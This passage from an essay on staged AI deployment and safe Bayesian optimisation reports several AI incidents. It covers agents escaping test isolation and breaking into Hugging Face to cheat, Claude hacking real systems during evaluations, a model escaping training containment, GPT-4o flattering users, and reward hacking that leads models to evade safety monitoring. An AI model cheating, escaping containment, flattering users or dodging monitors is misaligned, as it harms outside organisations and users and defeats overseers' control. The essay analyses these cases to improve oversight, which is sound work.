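This is good evidence that use can reveal failures that tests miss, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure of its own model. The evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem is weaker because it comes from OpenAI, which did not report the number of staff, sessions or incidents, or the share of unwanted actions that the monitor caught. Several weeks without a serious incident could cover a few hundred sessions or many thousands. The replay also tested only failures that OpenAI already knew about, and the model did not always repeat them.

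The newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the pause but criticised the remedy. Most of the changes make it easier to catch the model breaking its limits, and thezvi doubts that the model broke them mainly because it forgot instructions. It argues that iteration works if each incident leads the company to the underlying problem, but that a model that is repeatedly patched will find new ways around its limits as it becomes more capable. Later events give this some support, since what OpenAI had learned from one model in limited use was not enough to prevent a serious failure elsewhere. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites the July break-in at Hugging Face as one of two developments behind a further tightening of safeguards.

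### Replaying old conversations

A company can get some of the benefits of real use without exposing anyone to a new model. In OpenAI's deployment simulation method, engineers take recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply, and have the new model write one in its place. They count how many of the new replies are bad.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the usual tests. Its forecasts of rates were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The method would also have exposed a new kind of misbehaviour before release, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator but told the user it had run a search. However, the simulation later predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the true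 figure was 35.2.

These results weaken the claim that the evidence can come only from use, but more so for optimising than for widening. The conversations come from people who already use the service, so they are a good test of a new model for the same users and tools. If the company plans to add a new group of customers, it has none of their conversations to replay. It could use public ones instead, with some loss of accuracy. OpenAI found that the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when it replaced its own recent data with a public collection.

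A second model can imitate an agent's tools, so that the agent's actions have no real effects. OpenAI did this with 120,000 tasks from its staff. When the imitating model was given extra information, including a copy of the code the agent had been working on, a program used to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones did no better than chance. Simulating the tools would be a sensible step before giving an agent to even a small group of users.

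### How a staged rollout works

Suppose the company with the staff assistant now wants to offer it to 100,000 customers, who would make a million requests a day. In a staged rollout, the company might start with 1% of the customers. It should choose these 1,000 at random, because volunteers tend to be more skilled and more forgiving than other customers. The remaining customers keep the existing service, so the company can compare the two groups.

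Before starting, the company writes down what it will measure and which results would stop the rollout. The measures might include serious incidents, complaints and refusals of reasonable requests. If the company set the stopping criteria after seeing the results, managers keen to launch could find reasons to discount a bad one.

The waiting period that follows must be long enough for harm to happen and for someone to notice it. If customers typically take ten days to report a problem, a first week without reports is weak evidence of safety. Some effects take much longer. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a study of release methods, says that substantial research on a system's social effects usually takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

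The company then applies its rule for enlarging the group. For example, it might move to 10% of customers if there has been no serious incident and complaints are at most a tenth higher than in the comparison group. Otherwise it stays at 1% while it investigates, or rolls back the release.

A company that picks its own early users may choose friendly ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board should decide who gets early access. This would bring in a wider range of uses, and testers would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

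The company also has to test the rollback. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Testing only the monitoring would not have revealed this fault, because the monitoring worked. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI had a system that could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

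Even a working rollback has limits. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025 after an update made it flatter users, but it could not take back the replies they had already read. A leak can make rollback impossible. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the model, but someone leaked the model 12 days later.

### How many clean uses are enough

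A simple formula called the rule of three shows how much a clean record proves. Suppose that each use has the same probability p of causing a serious incident, and that uses are independent. The chance of seeing no incidents in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

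p ≈ 3/n

The company therefore needs 300,000 uses without an incident to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. One incident would raise that number to about 474,000.

The calculation assumes that the company notices every incident. If monitoring catches only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(s·n). The company in the example would receive 10,000 requests a day if it gave access to 1% of its customers, and 100,000 if it gave access to 10%.

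| Share of incidents caught | Clean uses needed | Days with 1% of customers | Days with 10% of customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300,000 | 30 | 3 |
| Half | 600,000 | 60 | 6 |
| One in ten | 3,000,000 | 300 | 30 |

The company needs to know s to use the table, and can estimate it by planting known failures and counting how many the monitor flags. OpenAI's replay of old tasks was a test of this kind, but without the resulting percentage, an outsider cannot calculate a bound from OpenAI's clean weeks.

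The bound also helps to set the size of the next step. After 300,000 clean uses, the true rate could still be 1 in 100,000. The company should be prepared for up to 30 incidents on average if the next stage has ten times as many uses, or up to six if it has twice as many. A tenfold step is reasonable for errors that the company can correct with an apology, but not for errors that put someone in hospital.

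Uses are rarely independent, which makes the true bound weaker. In 30 days, the 1,000 pilot customers make 300 requests each. If every customer asked for much the same thing each time, the pilot would be closer to 1,000 independent tests than 300,000, and the bound would be about 0.3% instead of 0.001%. Spreading the same number of requests over more customers would provide better evidence.

Optimising during the pilot creates another difficulty, because a clean record applies only to the version that was tested. If the company updates the model every two weeks, each version gets 140,000 uses at the 1% stage, which is too few to show that its incident rate is below about 1 in 47,000. The company could pool the records if it assumed that the updates did not affect safety. That assumption seems risky for larger updates, because in Williams and colleagues' data the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds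 of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Interleaving therefore works better if the company keeps the model fixed during each stage and makes several improvements together afterwards.

### Harms that a pilot reveals too late

A staged rollout works well for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible. If an assistant gives customers the wrong refund in one in 500 cases, a pilot will reveal this within a day and the company can pay the difference.

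Showing that a catastrophe occurs in fewer than one in a billion uses would take three billion uses without one, and if the rate were higher, the company might find out only when the catastrophe happened. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this objection to AI that far exceeds human abilities. It argues that scientific uncertainty does not oblige anyone to run an experiment that might kill everyone, and that the developer should have to show beforehand that the experiment won't.

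The best reply is that some catastrophes have frequent precursors. A company can count attempts to break a limit as well as successes, and it may see hundreds of blocked attempts before one does damage. OpenAI saw warnings of this kind from its long-running model, and thezvi agrees that improving capabilities a little at a time makes them more likely. But the company must be able to detect the attempts. A model that had learned which behaviour its monitors flagged might produce fewer warnings without being safer.

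A pilot can also fail to detect harms that develop slowly. Suppose that programmers who rely on an assistant gradually become worse at spotting errors in its code. The decline would not be measurable after two weeks, and within a year every customer might be using the product. Keeping a comparison group on the old version for a year would help, but few customers would agree to it.

Adversaries who discover a jailbreak during a pilot may deliberately save it. A criminal group, for example, has a good reason to wait until the product reaches 100,000 customers and the company is less vigilant. The rule of three fails here because the incident rate would jump as soon as the company admitted more users. Paying outsiders to report jailbreaks early gives some of them a reason not to wait, though it is unlikely to persuade a government's hackers.

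For these harms, the company needs evidence it can get without waiting for an incident, such as proof that the system cannot reach anything it could seriously damage. Since setting out iterative deployment, OpenAI has moved some way in this direction with its September 2026 guidelines on safety cases for training.

### Who bears the risk

Learning from use means users bear some of the risk. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry would be allowed to do it. The second claim is too strong, since drug and driverless-car companies also learn from people. But patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part, and regulators can stop the trial. Someone whose chat service switches to a new model may not know that a test is under way.

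Starting with a small, informed group reduces the harm from failures. If a pilot includes 1% of customers, the rest avoid any failures that show up at that stage. The company can tell participants what is new and what might go wrong, let them return to the old version, and give them a quick way to report problems. OpenAI says it may limit riskier models to trusted users, or release tools an AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

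However, people who know about a risk take more care, so their record may make the system look safer than it will be for the public. Employees are the easiest group to inform and monitor, but they may find it hard to refuse to take part, and they know far more about AI than most customers. The company can partly address these problems by moving from staff to informed volunteers and then to a random sample of customers, restarting its count of incident-free uses at each stage.

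Consent also covers only the people who give it. Only staff were using OpenAI's long-running model, but at least one of its unauthorised actions had effects outside the company. If a system can affect outsiders, a small pilot needs limits on its tools and network access as well as on the number of users.

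## How each order fails and what reveals the failure

SafeOpt and StageOpt keep every test safe, in whatever order they run them, but only if the assumptions behind their theorems are true. Deployment can still fail even when the evidence is sound, for example if the company changes the model after testing it or if users start doing something new. Widening first and optimising frequently each make different failures more likely.

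### False certification

Both algorithms need B, an upper limit on the norm of the true safety function. The norm is a number that rises as a curve gets more and sharper bumps. If B is too low, the confidence bounds are too narrow and the algorithm may certify an unsafe setting. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured how often this leads to unsafe tests. As far as they knew, nobody who had put SafeOpt into practice had calculated the bounds from the theory. Engineers had used rules of thumb such as β = 2, which Berkenkamp and colleagues chose for their drone.

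The experiment used 100 random curves with a norm of 10, each with a safety threshold slightly below its average height. Each version of the algorithm ran 10,000 times per curve, with 20 tests per run. In the last column, 100% is the highest point on the curve and 0% is the safety threshold.

| Version | Unsafe runs, all curves | Unsafe runs, worst curve | Runs that never got started | Result reached |
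|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (the proposed remedy) | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

The versions with a stated B had a permitted failure rate of 1%. With B at a quarter of its true value, the average failure rate stayed below 1%, but more than 13% of runs on the worst curve were unsafe. A low average over many problems is weak reassurance for a company, which has only one safety function and doesn't know in advance whether it is an easy one. Choosing a very high B doesn't solve the problem either, because with B at twice its true value, no run was unsafe but two-thirds of the runs never got started.

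Engineers have no known way to derive a valid B from what they usually know about a machine. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) therefore concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms relying on B are safe in practice.

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, does not use B for safety. It needs only L, the most that safety can change per unit of distance, and E, the largest possible error in a reading. After a reading y at setting x, it certifies any setting x′ for which

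y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

In the autonomy example, suppose a test of level 2 measures a safety of 2.7, E is 0.2 and L is 1. Level 4 has a safety of at least 2.7 − 0.2 − 2 = 0.5, so it joins the envelope. Level 5's safety could be as low as −0.5, so it stays out. If L and E are right, every test is certain to be safe, not just very likely. The Gaussian process still helps choose the next test, but errors in it can now only waste tests.

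LoSBO's results look better than a real user could expect, because the team calculated L, the bound on how fast the function can change, from the true curve and added 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can at least judge how fast a quantity might change, whereas a norm means little to them. LoSBO also isn't guaranteed to find the whole reachable region.

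In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) still use the bound B, but they estimate it from the norms of random functions that fit the readings. Like the 2026 method by Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, their method works only if the true function resembles the random ones.

A false assumption can cause either order to fail, but it can do more damage when a company widens first, because the company runs more tests near the edge of the envelope and may certify a large region before anyone uses it. Under interleaving, the company uses each small extension before adding the next, so it may discover the mistake while the envelope is still small.

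The warning sign is that too many results fall outside their predicted ranges. If the company writes down a 95% range before each of 20 tests, it should expect about one result to fall outside its range. If the ranges were correct, five or more results would fall outside only about 0.3% of the time, so at that count the company should stop widening and return to conditions it has tested directly.

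AI companies have a similar problem when their evidence weakens as their models improve. OpenAI found this with GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than its predecessor. If a monitor caught 80% of incidents with one model and 40% with the next, a company would need twice as many clean uses to justify the same claim. The company can detect a drop in the catch rate by planting known failures again for every new model.

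### Tests that cause harm

A safety test can itself cause an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products, in an environment that it believed would keep them off the internet. The models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to cheat on the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data, and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. They also copied some private test material into a public dataset. Within days they had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

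According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work. None of this improved their scores. Most agents already had the answer they needed and wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject it.

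OpenAI missed several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, so staff repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. The security alert that led OpenAI to discover the intrusion came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had made it public.

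The test itself also gave cause for concern, because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. An agent that rarely gives up and cannot succeed by permitted means has more reason to look for other means. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* adds that expert assessments and earlier test scores had already suggested that such models could carry out this kind of attack. OpenAI could have set its containment standard accordingly.

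OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It was not using that kind of monitoring on these tests. The estimate may be generous because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

The main outside check on OpenAI's account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days for it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period leaves out the signs in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

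OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. An error had left a partner company's test environment connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told Claude that there was no connection. In the most serious case, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

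Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who reviewed 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of most tests, after they had finished. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

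Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, largely because Claude kept writing in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. After more experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Some of its new monitors would have missed the case it found most worrying, because they too accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. A company that relies on a model's own account of its behaviour can therefore misjudge a failure even after finding it.

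*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that a model Meta was developing also hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access.

Testing therefore needs its own operating envelope. In the theory, testing a setting means using the system at that setting, so the algorithms test only settings they have already certified. But AI companies leave the certified envelope when they switch off safeguards to see what a model can do. Such a test is safe only if the test environment limits the harm the safeguards would have prevented, and a company needs evidence that it does before starting.

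Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out such rules for the company and its partners. Testers should cut off internet access by default and confirm that it is off before every evaluation. They should first let the model try to escape, under close supervision, and check that the main task has a permitted solution. The instructions should state what the model may not do, and a live monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds.

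OpenAI now monitors its strongest models in all training and tests that involve tools, and staff should pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. However, stricter isolation can make tests less informative, because a model may behave differently in a sealed environment than it does with real tools.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR proposes companies log all such incidents and have the worst ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. With a log of minor incidents, OpenAI might have connected what one team saw in May with what another was repairing in July.

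A company that widens first is more likely to cause harm through its tests, because it runs more of them at the start, before it has much experience of the model in use. A company that interleaves widening and optimising gets more of its evidence from customers using the model with the safeguards on, though any failures then affect those customers. Optimising can also make later tests more dangerous. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in.

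### Optimising out of the tested range

Training can change behaviour that a company has already approved. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the effect, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

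OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Engineers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that OpenAI had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

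The new version generally did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. However, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts.

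The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault. Engineers had trained the model partly on user ratings and then judged it partly by them, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the trial. In the theory's notation, sycophancy was a safety measure g that nobody had listed. SafeOpt and StageOpt require a setting to pass every listed measure, but they don't protect against unlisted harms.

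OpenAI added a check for sycophancy to its release tests. It also said that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even if user trials looked good and nobody could measure the problem precisely. It planned to try some updates on volunteers first, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates. It had not announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

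Further training can make a model less safe in conditions where it has already been tested. Optimising first and interleaving are most exposed to this failure because they change the model early and often. Widening first only postpones the risk until the later training. The best warning comes from a measure not used in training. If user ratings rise while independent testers become uneasy, the company should delay the release or roll it back.

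A company can also catch the problem during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing remarks to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible and resumed from the earlier version. In April it paused all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as being broken or open to cheating.

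To see how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks at which models could cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. It had not misbehaved to this degree before the training. The experiment shows that optimising for a badly chosen reward can damage behaviour well beyond the tasks involved, but it does not show how often this happens, because it used a far higher concentration of faulty tasks than normal training would.

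### Changed conditions

The envelope can also shrink when the company changes nothing. SafeOpt never removes a setting that it has certified, which is reasonable only if the safety function stays the same. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, developed an algorithm called TVSafeOpt for problems where it changes. Let M be the most that the safety of any setting can change in one period. In each period, TVSafeOpt widens its old confidence intervals by M in both directions, combines them with any new evidence, and recalculates the safe set. A setting x′ belongs to the new set if some setting x in the previous set satisfies

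ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) − M ≥ h

The extra M allows for change during the coming period. Without new tests, the lower bounds keep falling, so the safe set shrinks, and the algorithm stops if the set becomes empty.

In the autonomy example, tests put the safety of level 5 between 0.4 and 0.8, with a threshold of 0. Suppose safety can fall by up to 0.1 a month. After four months without a test, the lower bound for level 5 is 0. Subtracting another 0.1 for the coming month puts it below the threshold, at −0.1, so level 5 leaves the envelope. Level 4, whose lower bound started at 1.2, leaves after 12 months. Level 2, the original seed, started at 2.5 and leaves last, after 25 months.

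Li and colleagues compared TVSafeOpt with SafeOpt on a simulated station with three gas compressors and changing demand. TVSafeOpt's safe sets had 74% fewer violations than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and its total performance shortfall was 75% larger. On an artificial problem where the seed itself became unsafe at times, SafeOpt kept classifying it as safe. TVSafeOpt detected the change, and its total shortfall was 77% smaller. Letting the envelope contract therefore reduces coverage, but it does not always make the system less useful.

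New attackers are one cause of change for an AI company. OpenAI's evidence about GPT-2 was reassuring because the people discussing misuse seemed to lack the skill for it, but that evidence would go out of date once another tool supplied the skill. Experts told Axios (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026) that freely downloadable models would be able to repeat the attack on Hugging Face within months. A company that had shown that its agent was safe from amateur attackers would then have to repeat the test with attackers who use those models.

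Existing users also change what they use a model for. OpenAI observed that by spring 2025 people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. An over-agreeable reply does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone choosing an essay title. The tools available to an agent change as well. If a website the agent already uses adds a payment button, the agent can do something that nobody tested.

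TVSafeOpt works only if the company knows a limit, M, on how fast safety can change. The company may be able to know this for gradual changes in what users ask. But a jailbreak, like the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension, can weaken a safeguard in a single day, and an M large enough to cover such a jump would immediately leave the envelope empty. For sudden changes, the company needs a way to narrow access quickly when someone reports a problem.

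Widening first is more exposed to changing circumstances because it gathers more evidence before using it. Suppose a team can certify one condition a week and the evidence stays valid for 26 weeks. After 40 weeks of widening, only the latest 26 conditions have current evidence, and keeping them up to date would take all of the team's time. A company can avoid this by giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and certifying no more conditions than it can retest in time. New kinds of request, new attack tools and a rising rate of blocked attempts are reasons to retest before that date.

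### Safe conditions beyond an unsafe gap

Stepwise widening cannot cross a stretch of unsafe conditions, whether a company widens first or alternates widening with optimising. A company that optimises first may never widen far enough to discover that stretch.

If widening stops while more valuable conditions outside the envelope could still be safe, the cause may be a gap or excessive caution. In the experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, most runs with B at twice its true value never got started, although safe settings lay close to the seed. A company should therefore check whether its bounds are too wide before it looks for a way across the gap.

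Li and colleagues mention two algorithms, GoSafe and GoSafeOpt, that look for separate safe regions. Like SOOPER, GoSafe relies on a safe backup. The backup takes over if a robot gets too close to a limit, so the robot can try a setting that nobody has certified. A backup suits harm that develops slowly enough to interrupt, such as a robot arm beginning to swing too far. It does not suit dangerous instructions, which a company cannot take back after a user has read them.

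A company can sometimes go around a gap by changing another axis of the envelope. Suppose an agent is dangerous when a person checks only some of its actions, unless it is confined to an isolated computer. The company can add the isolation while the person still checks everything, then reduce the checking. This avoids the dangerous combination, although the company still needs evidence for each new combination it uses. Alternatively, it can gather evidence for a new safe seed beyond the gap, for example in a simulation, but it must then trust the simulation without nearby experience to compare it with.

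### Certifying more than anyone needs

Widening can also be a poor use of time even when it succeeds. A company might spend months showing that its assistant is safe for running code, then learn that its customers only wanted web search. Widening therefore needs a stopping rule like the one Anthropic used when it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in spring 2026 and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer.

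Widening first risks this waste most, because the company chooses what to certify before learning much about what users want. If users make no requests under the certified conditions, the company should switch to goal-directed widening.

After paying for months of tests, managers may also want to use everything the tests allow, as cancer researchers did when they adopted the maximum tolerated dose as the treatment dose. Suppose each certified condition has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe after all. A company that uses five conditions has about a 5% chance of using at least one that is unsafe, and a company that uses 40 has a 33% chance. Companies should therefore be free to use a certified condition, but should make it the default only after a comparison shows a benefit that users would notice.

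### Warning signs and responses

| Failure | Most exposed order | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certification | Widening first | Too many results fall outside their predicted ranges, or monitors catch fewer planted failures | Return to directly tested conditions and recalculate the bounds |
| Harmful tests | Widening first | Agents probe their surroundings or persist with tasks that have no permitted solution | Pause the tests, strengthen the isolation and monitor every run live |
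| Optimising out of the tested range | Optimising first and interleaving | User ratings rise while independent testers object | Roll back, then add the missing safety measure to the release tests |
| Changed conditions | Widening first | New kinds of request, new attack tools or new jailbreaks | Retest, and narrow access until the results are in |
| Unsafe gap | All orders, though optimising first may never discover it | Widening stops while valuable conditions outside might still be safe | Check for excessive caution, then add safeguards or establish a new seed |
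| Unneeded widening | Widening first | Nobody asks to use the certified conditions | Stop, or widen only towards a goal |
| Pressure to use whatever is certified | Widening first | The certified limit becomes the default without a comparison | Require evidence of benefit before use |
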